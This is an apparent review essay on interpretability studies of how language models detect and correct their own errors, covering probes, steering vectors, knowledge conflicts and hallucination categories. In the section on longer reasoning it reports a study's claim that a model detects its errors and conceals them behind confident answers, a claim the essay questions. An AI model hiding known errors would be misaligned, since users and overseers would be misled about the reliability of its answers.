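In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), models often corrected an error in text from someone else but left the same error alone when it was placed in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this "blind spot" at 64.5% across fourteen open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. That word can't supply missing knowledge, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui suggests that they rarely did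 so because their training text contained few examples of writers correcting themselves.

### Whether the model uses the evaluation

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the line break affects Gemma's verdict. They measured how well the model separates right from wrong answers with

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model endorses both equally often. In this test d′ was normally 1.17, and it fell to 0.09 when the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which hid the answer from the model. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer.

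Restoring the line break at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered all of it. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too.

By contrast, removing the signal by replacing the hidden state at the line break with an average had almost no effect at any layer. Doing the same to the last answer token at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and replacing both lowered it to 0.31. The line break therefore seems to hold a partial copy of information that is also available at the end of the answer, so it can support the verdict without being necessary for it.

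Restoring the line break may also restore the identity of the answer, which the model could then evaluate again. An earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), helps to rule this out, though it tested stated confidence, not yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers took the hidden state at the line break from a question Gemma answered with low confidence and put it into one Gemma answered with high confidence. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect.

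The same study found that changing the hidden state just before the answer did not affect stated confidence, even though that state produces the answer's first token. This also suggests that the model evaluates its answer separately from choosing it.

The main findings held in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the hidden state predicted with an AUROC of 0.917 which wrong answers the model rejected. They also held when Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For wrong answers, a probe trained on this sentence task reached an AUROC of 0.897 on the trivia questions, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.573 on the sentence task. The model's evaluation of its own answers seems partly general and partly specific to the task.

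The arithmetic check that Bertolazzi and colleagues found works differently, because its consistency heads compare two numbers that are both in the text. When a trivia answer is wrong, the text has no second value to compare it with, so the model has to compare it with what it learned in training. The researchers also planted the arithmetic errors, so the experiment shows how models check a given solution rather than how they register their own mistakes.

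### Which errors the model can correct

The trivia experiment offers some evidence on whether the signal distinguishes between errors. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which of these would be right, and a combination of such measures did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.475). The hidden state at the line break was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.614.

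With 856 cases, this figure has a margin of about 0.04 either way from sampling error alone. The signal is probably real, but it ranks a correctable error above an uncorrectable one only about 61% of the time. Some of it may come from the wording of the questions and answers, since a classifier given only their words and lengths predicted whether the second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.585. The comparison is rough, because Kumaran and colleagues don't specify whether the 0.585 covers only the changed wrong answers.

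The corresponding figure was 0.679 in Qwen and 0.862 for the sentence task, where a wrong label leaves only two alternatives. It was also above 0.8 for the wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote. But Gemma had originally answered most of those questions correctly, so predicting whether it will correct a wrong answer to them is nearly the same as predicting whether it knows the right one.

The probes for correctable errors did not transfer between tasks, scoring 0.477 and 0.547 when each was tested on the other task. The experiments therefore give no evidence of a general signal that an error is correctable. Even a strong signal of this kind would distinguish errors by their remedy, such as trying again or looking something up, rather than by what went wrong.

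In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar distinction in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They gave hard mathematics problems to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. For each failed attempt, they restarted the model from many points in its reasoning to see whether it could still reach the right answer. Some attempts were hopeless from the start, some became hopeless after a particular step, and others could have succeeded from any point.

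A classifier using the larger model's internal activity could distinguish the first two kinds of failure, but its AUROC was only 0.055 higher than that of the best method without access to that activity. The advantage was 0.049 in the smaller model.

A more ordinary probe, trained to predict whether the final answer was right, missed 81% of the larger model's attempts that became hopeless partway and 47% of those that could still have succeeded. A probe with a different training design used the same hidden states but ranked these two kinds of error in the opposite order, so the ordering depends on the probe as well as the model. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning.

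### Errors in longer reasoning

A probe on a model's hidden states can predict wrong answers in mathematical reasoning even when the model expresses confidence. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report an AUROC of about 0.95 for such a probe in Qwen2.5-3B. The model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. After the first reasoning step, the probe's AUROC was 0.79. They conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them.

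However, a signal that appears before the mistake can only predict it, and the difficulty of the problem could explain the signal. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong attempts scored higher on average, but across only 18 problems. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was not significant and went in the opposite direction.

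The researchers also generated twelve solutions to each problem and kept the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This gave an accuracy of 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the twelve was right for 88% of the problems, so a probe that recognised bad solutions should have chosen much better. This is further evidence that the probe's high AUROC probably depends a lot on differences between easy and hard problems.

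Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the model's reasoning by subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden states. Accuracy changed by at most a few percentage points unless the subtraction was very strong, and they describe the signal as "diagnostic, not causal". But removing the signal may leave the error in place, so this experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the signal. They would need to test whether the model gets worse at noticing mistakes without it.

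Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted slips such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of four models as they solved school-level word problems. In the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the slip usually led to a wrong conclusion in the reasoning, but the final answer was still right in 55% to 78% of cases. The models rarely mentioned the slip.

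The researchers then computed a "critique vector", the average hidden state during these recovered answers minus the average during answers that followed sound reasoning. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the problems with planted slips from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also helped the models find faulty steps in other solutions, by about 5 percentage points on one benchmark. It sometimes made them reject sound solutions too, so part of the effect may be a greater tendency to judge any reasoning faulty.

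The models recovered much less often from their own mistakes. On the same kind of problem, they gave a right final answer after wrong reasoning in only about 5% to 11% of cases. This is probably because a planted error contradicts what the model would have computed, while a natural error comes from that computation, and repeating it tends to produce the same result. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the second sample of evidence is too similar to the first.

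Recognising that an answer is wrong may be harder for models than repairing it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models write their reasoning as separate steps, find the first faulty one and restart from just before it. When the researchers indicated which answers were wrong, self-correction gains were 15% to 31%. Without that help, the method matched or outperformed existing ones, but models still had trouble verifying their own answers.

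### Comparison with the ERN and the error positivity

The signal in a model after it answers a trivia question resembles the error positivity more than the ERN. Both follow the response and vary with how the model or person later judges it. According to *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, the error positivity does not simply reflect uncertainty, since a signal that did would be largest when people could not tell whether they were wrong. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* describes a closely related brain signal that builds up after the choice until the person reports an error, and calls it a second-order decision variable.

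People can also evaluate their answers automatically. Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025), in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks*, had 21 people judge quickly which of two squares contained more dots, and did not mention confidence to them. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise errors from brain activity 250 to 350 milliseconds after the response. In a later task about the pitch of sounds, the classifier distinguished right from wrong answers and predicted how confident people were in answers they considered correct. This automatic evaluation resembles the one Gemma makes before it is told to check its answer. The transfer between tasks also suggests that much of the human signal is general and does not identify the kind of mistake.

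The ERN is a poorer match because it can begin before the response is complete, while the model can evaluate an answer only once the answer's tokens are in its input. The ERN also often occurs when people do not notice their mistakes, so the equivalent in a model would be a signal that separates wrong answers from right ones even when the model endorses both. The AUROC of 0.958 instead measures how well wrong answers that Gemma endorses can be separated from wrong answers that it rejects.

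Kumaran and colleagues propose that the second evaluation can make a different answer more probable than the one the model gave. This would resemble the competition between responses in the conflict account of the ERN. However, their probes predict verdicts and corrections, and do not measure whether two answers are active at once.

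## Whether conflict and different causes of wrong answers leave different traces

To find out whether two answers are active at once, researchers need a separate measure for each. Next-word probabilities aren't separate measures because they add up to 1, so the probability of one answer can rise only if others fall.

The source of the conflict also matters. A question about the capital of Australia may activate both Canberra and Sydney, even if the prompt mentions neither. A prompt that names New York as the capital of France contradicts what the model learned in training, but New York need not compete with Paris, since the model may reject it immediately. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a classification that includes both kinds of conflict and a third, contradictions between passages in the prompt.

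### Conflict between competing answers

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) measured two answers separately while a model reasoned about questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The prompt first stated a false answer, such as New York. The study tests one proposed indicator of consciousness in AI but does not claim that the models are conscious.

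The researchers copied a hidden state into a second run of the same model, where it replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, they counted that hidden state as encoding Paris. An answer's dominance φ at a given token is the share of layers that pass this test. The conflict score for that token is

conflict = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

Like the measure in the conflict account of the ERN, this score includes the product of the two activations. The last factor lowers the score further when one answer dominates. The score is 0.81 if both activations are 0.9, 0.018 if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, and 0.01 if both are 0.1. The researchers averaged the score over all the text the model generated before its final answer.

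Llama 3.3 70B answered 300 questions under two instructions. One was to treat the user's input as authoritative in case of conflict, and the other was to trust its own knowledge. The table shows how often the model adopted the false suggestion in the third of cases with the least conflict and in the third with the most.

| Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the user | 39% | 53% |
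| Trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |

More conflict was associated with closer obedience to the instruction. The difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.039), and it was stronger among the 147 questions that fell into the same third under both instructions (p = 0.003). The fall from 11% to 7% is only four answers in a hundred, so it could easily be due to chance. The much smaller Qwen3-4B showed similar trends. Gemma 3 27B always adopted the suggestion when told to follow the user, so there was no variation to explain.

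Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that models may track their own conflict and use it to regulate their behaviour, but uncertainty alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model chooses the answer with more support, and an instruction adds 2 points of support to the answer it favours. The instruction then decides the outcome when the two answers start level (high conflict), but not when one leads by 5 points (low conflict). If the false suggestion leads in a tenth of the low-conflict cases, the model adopts it in 10% of those cases, whichever answer the instruction favours. In high-conflict cases, the model always adopts the suggestion if the instruction favours it and never does otherwise. As conflict increases, adoption therefore rises under one instruction and falls under the other, even though no part of the model tracks conflict.

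The written reasoning could also explain the result. A model that writes "the user says New York, but I know it is Paris" will probably encode both cities, and it may then follow the instruction about conflicts because it has just described a conflict.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran a causal test that avoids the problem with the written reasoning. In cases where the model had kept its stored answer, they added hidden states encoding both answers while holding the generated text fixed. This raised the conflict score. It flipped 10.3% of answers when the instruction favoured the suggestion, but only 1.4% when it favoured the stored answer. They argue that steering alone can't explain the difference, because the added activity was the same in both conditions.

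The model that adds up support also predicts this difference. Suppose the stored answer leads by 3 points before the instruction. Instructing the language model to follow the user cuts the lead to 1, and instructing it to trust its own knowledge raises the lead to 5. Any disturbance that adds 1.5 points to the suggestion will then flip the answer in the first condition but not in the second. In a separate steering experiment, random noise flipped 4.6% of answers and an unrelated hidden state flipped 6.5%, compared with 28% for a hidden state encoding the rejected answer. The conflict test needs the same controls, because ordinary disturbance could account for some of the 10.3%.

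A better test would compare cases where both answers have a dominance of 0.9 with cases where both have 0.1. The model is equally undecided between the answers in the two sets, but the conflict scores are 0.81 and 0.01. If the model followed instructions more closely in the high-conflict cases, indecision alone could not explain the difference.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether models can report how dominant an answer is. They showed a model 30 prompts, each labeled from 1 to 3 for how dominant one of the answers was in the model's own activity, and asked it to label new prompts. Llama and Gemma were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The models may have learned which prompts tend to get high labels, but each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's when the two differed. Adding a hidden state for the suggested answer raised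 the share of cases in which Gemma labeled that answer "high" from 17% to 47%, while adding one for an unrelated answer had little effect.

This is the study's best evidence of monitoring, but it concerns the strength of one answer, not conflict between two answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the model could read the added content as it reads any other content, without a separate process that monitors its own activity.

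### Clashes between the prompt and stored knowledge

The competing answers in that experiment came from prompts that contradicted stored knowledge, so the results can't separate the effects of competition from those of contradiction. Earlier work looked for a signal of the contradiction itself. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) recorded which answers Llama 3 8B gave without an added passage. They then added a passage that supported or contradicted each answer, and trained probes to tell the two conditions apart before the model answered.

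The probes were no better than guessing in the earliest layers, began to improve around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14, with an accuracy of about 90%. A second set of probes, which predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its stored knowledge, improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before it chooses a source. But the probes may detect the choice later only because it is harder to read from the hidden states.

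It is also unclear whether the first probes detected conflict with stored knowledge or just implausible text. A passage that names Lyon as the capital of France contradicts what the model has stored, but it is also false, so a general signal for implausible text would respond to it. The dataset creates its contradictions by replacing a name in an otherwise unchanged passage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise this method in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* for producing shallow contradictions. One control would be to alter passages about facts the model never learned. The altered passages would be just as false but would not contradict its stored knowledge.

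Later studies have focused on how models choose between stored knowledge and a passage that contradicts it. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states for questions on their own and for the same questions after a contradictory passage, then subtracted one average from the other. When they added the resulting direction, Gemma 2 9B gave its stored answer 81% of the time on one dataset, up from 33%. When they subtracted it, the model gave the passage's answer 65% of the time, up from 53%. The effects on Llama 3.1 8B were smaller, with stored answers rising from 34% to 57% and passage answers from 49% to 56%.

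A direction made this way might mostly represent the presence of a passage. Lou and colleagues therefore made other directions using passages that agreed with the right answer or were irrelevant, and the contradictory passages gave the strongest control. Moving a hidden state along that direction changes which source the model follows, but this does not show that the model had an internal signal that the sources conflicted.

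It also doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to choose. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying the authority of a false claim. Models were more likely to answer "purple" after "The grass is definitely purple" than after "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." They found a direction for authority using true claims, so that it could not depend on conflict. Then, at eight layers, they swapped the values along this direction between the two versions of each false claim.

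Let p_H and p_L be the shares of prompts on which the model follows the high- and low-authority claims, and p′_H and p′_L the shares after the exchange. Shih and colleagues measured the effect as

gap closure = [(p′_L − p_L) + (p_H − p′_H)] / (p_H − p_L)

The result was 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for OLMo 2 7B, and close to zero for random directions. These figures are out of a maximum of 200%, because the formula adds the effects of two exchanges, each of which would equal the whole gap if it worked perfectly. The average exchange therefore reproduced about 34%, 28% and 15% of authority's effect. This is good evidence that the models use the direction, along with other information.

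The direction was fairly specific to its task. A direction learned from the colours of things closed only 9% of the gap for questions about what things are made of, compared with 57% for one learned from such questions. In another experiment, a probe for authority transferred almost perfectly between facts about countries and facts about states (AUROC of at least 0.995), but changing the transferred direction at any single layer hardly affected which source the model followed. The effect may have been weak partly because only one layer was changed at a time.

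### Whether models distinguish kinds of conflict

Yang and colleagues collected six kinds of contradiction between passages in a prompt. Some passages gave facts from different dates, some referred to different people with the same name, and others contained misinformation or faulty reasoning. They trained a separate probe for each kind at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell contradictory prompts from consistent ones.

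Probes detected most kinds of conflict with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts over dates and shared names became detectable earliest, and those involving misinformation and faulty reasoning became detectable later. This doesn't show that the model represents the kinds separately, because the researchers did not test the probe for one kind on another. A single conflict signal could appear earlier when the contradiction is easier to spot. The six kinds also came largely from different datasets, with different subjects and styles.

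The model made poor use of what the probes detected. Conflicts over dates were among the earliest to become detectable, but the model correctly answered only 19.5% of the questions about them, a lower share than for misinformation or faulty reasoning.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, trained a single probe to distinguish three kinds of conflict: between a picture and text, between a picture and the model's stored knowledge, and between text and stored knowledge. They studied three models that reason in writing about pictures and text. An AI system supplied the labels by marking where the written reasoning relied on incompatible facts.

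The probe missed 47% of the tokens with a conflict and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. When it detected a conflict, it classified it correctly for 99% of the tokens where text contradicted stored knowledge, 95% where a picture contradicted text, and 81% where a picture contradicted stored knowledge. It did better with whole stretches of reasoning than with single tokens.

This is closer to a typed signal than six separate probes are, but each example contained only one kind of conflict. The probe may therefore have detected the kind of task rather than the kind of conflict, especially since the conflicts between text and stored knowledge did not depend on a picture. Tang and colleagues could check this by testing whether a probe can sort the conflict-free steps from the same examples. The labels also come from what the model wrote, so the probe may partly detect wording that expresses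 a contradiction.

### Not knowing and failing to use knowledge

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the right one or because it failed to use what it had learned. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases by asking three models each question six times under a neutral prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model was never right and as known if it was always right, and they left out the questions in between. For the known facts, they then tried to induce an error by changing the prompt.

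Even mild changes to the prompt caused some errors. Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for answers that were entirely factual and precise. Across the altered prompts, the models wrongly answered 4% to 24% of the questions they had seemed able to answer correctly. The highest rates came from prompts that began with several false answers to other questions.

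Another instruction, to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts but only 1% to 3% of those on unknown facts. Some difference is almost inevitable given the definitions, because a model is more likely to recover an answer it got right six times out of six than one it never got right.

Classifiers trained on hidden states could distinguish errors on unknown facts, errors on known facts and correct answers with accuracy well above chance. But the questions a model never answers correctly are probably more obscure, and a classifier could detect that obscurity without detecting why a particular answer was wrong. Comparing errors with correct answers on known facts is less open to this objection, but it still identifies only that the model failed, not why.

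### Errors that rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted errors more finely. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated each question in 30 rewordings, with several instructions and five settings for the randomness of word choice. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did but some answers expressed doubt, they called it expressed uncertainty. If every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. They count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations.

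How an error is categorized depends heavily on the prompts used to test it. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the errors, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The instruction can't have changed why the model got the original question wrong. A confabulation in this scheme is therefore an error that the model neither corrected nor expressed doubt about under a particular set of prompts.

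They then used the labels to compare 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table gives averages for the seven uncertainty-based detectors, with and without the invitation to admit ignorance. Correction rates are shares of the errors that a method had detected.

| Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, without the invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
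| Missed, with it | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, without the invitation | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected, with it | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The clearest difference is in the corrections. The averages for detection are less reliable because miss rates varied between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. Methods that supplied outside information did better on confabulations but corrected only about 20% of them.

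Methods that read uncertainty from a model's internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, while methods that relied on stated uncertainty did worst on confabulations. This suggests that confabulations leave some internal sign even when the answer sounds confident. But only four methods read internal states, and each detector scores how likely an answer is to be wrong, not what kind of error it is. A single signal that grows with the model's ignorance could also explain the result, since it would be stronger for confabulations.

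A lucky guess can also make a question count as a semantic illusion when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model guesses correctly once in 20 tries. If the tries are independent, it will be right at least once in 40% of sets of ten rewordings and in 79% of sets of thirty. In a typical semantic illusion, the right answer appeared in 17% of the rewordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model gave the right answer every time, so their study leaves out questions that a model answers correctly in one try out of six, which count as semantic illusions in the other study.

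### Four proposed causes

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose that many errors come from misleading associations. They asked a model which musician was linked to Warner Bros. Records but not to the All-Stars, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The model wrongly chose Clapton, who had played with the All-Stars. Both men had recorded for Warner Bros., but the label may have been more strongly associated with Clapton in the training text.

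The detector removes the keyword that most affects the answer, then measures how the remaining keywords affect it. If a misleading keyword caused an error, removing it should let the model produce the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing the keyword that supported it should only lower the model's confidence.

Tong and colleagues divide errors into four groups: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the context, and unstable reasoning. They expect their detector to work best on distraction. The table compares the detector's AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B with the best AUROC among three detectors that use hidden states.

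| Questions | Errors labelled as distraction | Keyword removal | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, known facts only | 57% | 0.910 | 0.730 |
| Scientists, all facts | 35% | 0.794 | 0.657 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11% | 0.949 | 0.873 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47% | 0.747 | 0.806 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 57% | 0.919 | 0.869 |

The two rows about scientists fit the prediction, since the detector did better where distraction was more common. Contrary to the prediction, the detector achieved its highest AUROC on the trivia questions, which had the smallest share of distraction errors. The comparison is rough because the labelling rules differ between datasets. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that each cause has a detector suited to it.

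Tong and colleagues assigned the labels afterwards, from separate tests of what the model knew and from its repeated answers. They say the labels do not uniquely identify the mechanism behind an error. To link the detectors to the causes, they would need to report how well each detector performed on each group of errors within the same dataset.

### Probes for misconceptions

The most detailed categories of error come from mathematics teaching. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) used multiple-choice maths questions. Experts had labelled wrong options with the misconception that would lead a student to choose them, such as using the same operation where the inverse is needed. The researchers trained probes to identify 23 misconceptions from the hidden states of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

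The probes were right 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 9.6% for always naming the most common misconception. The test and training questions covered different topics, so the probes had not just memorised which misconception went with which topic.

The probes did almost as well when the model had seen only the question and not the wrong option, with an accuracy of 40% to 45%. Seeing the option raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points in five models and lowered it by 1.5 points in the sixth. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that models may anticipate likely mistakes as they read a question. As a control, they used probes to predict the letter of the correct option from the question alone, and the probes did little better than guessing.

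A simpler explanation is that the probes recognised the kind of problem. Equations lead to different mistakes than questions about angles do, and the prompt also named the topic. The hidden state for the question alone is the same for all its wrong options, so it cannot show which misconception lies behind a particular option. The control with the correct letter does not test this explanation, because the position of the right answer is unrelated to the kind of problem. A classifier given only the words of the question would be a better comparison.

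The labels also describe students' misconceptions, and the models only read the wrong options, so the probes don't show why a model makes its own mistakes in mathematics. Kavuri and colleagues did not change the hidden states to test whether the models use the information, and they covered only 23 of the 1,604 misconceptions in the dataset.

### Errors with a known cause

Labels based on a model's answers leave the cause of an error uncertain, but researchers can also introduce a known cause through training. In one experiment, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. They varied how often the training text linked each person to a fact, then tested which person the models chose when a question mentioned that fact. In Qwen2.5, a measure of preference for the more frequently linked person rose from 0.03 with equal exposure to 0.23 with the greatest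 difference in exposure. Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3 showed the same trend.

The experiment measured answers, not hidden states, but the same approach could produce wrong answers whose causes researchers know in advance. They could leave one fact out of the training text, teach a false version of another, and teach a third correctly but add a distracting detail to the question. If the facts were otherwise equally familiar, researchers could then test whether a probe can identify the causes of errors about new fictional people. Removing the signal for distraction should change how the model handles distracting details but not how it responds to questions about facts it never learned.
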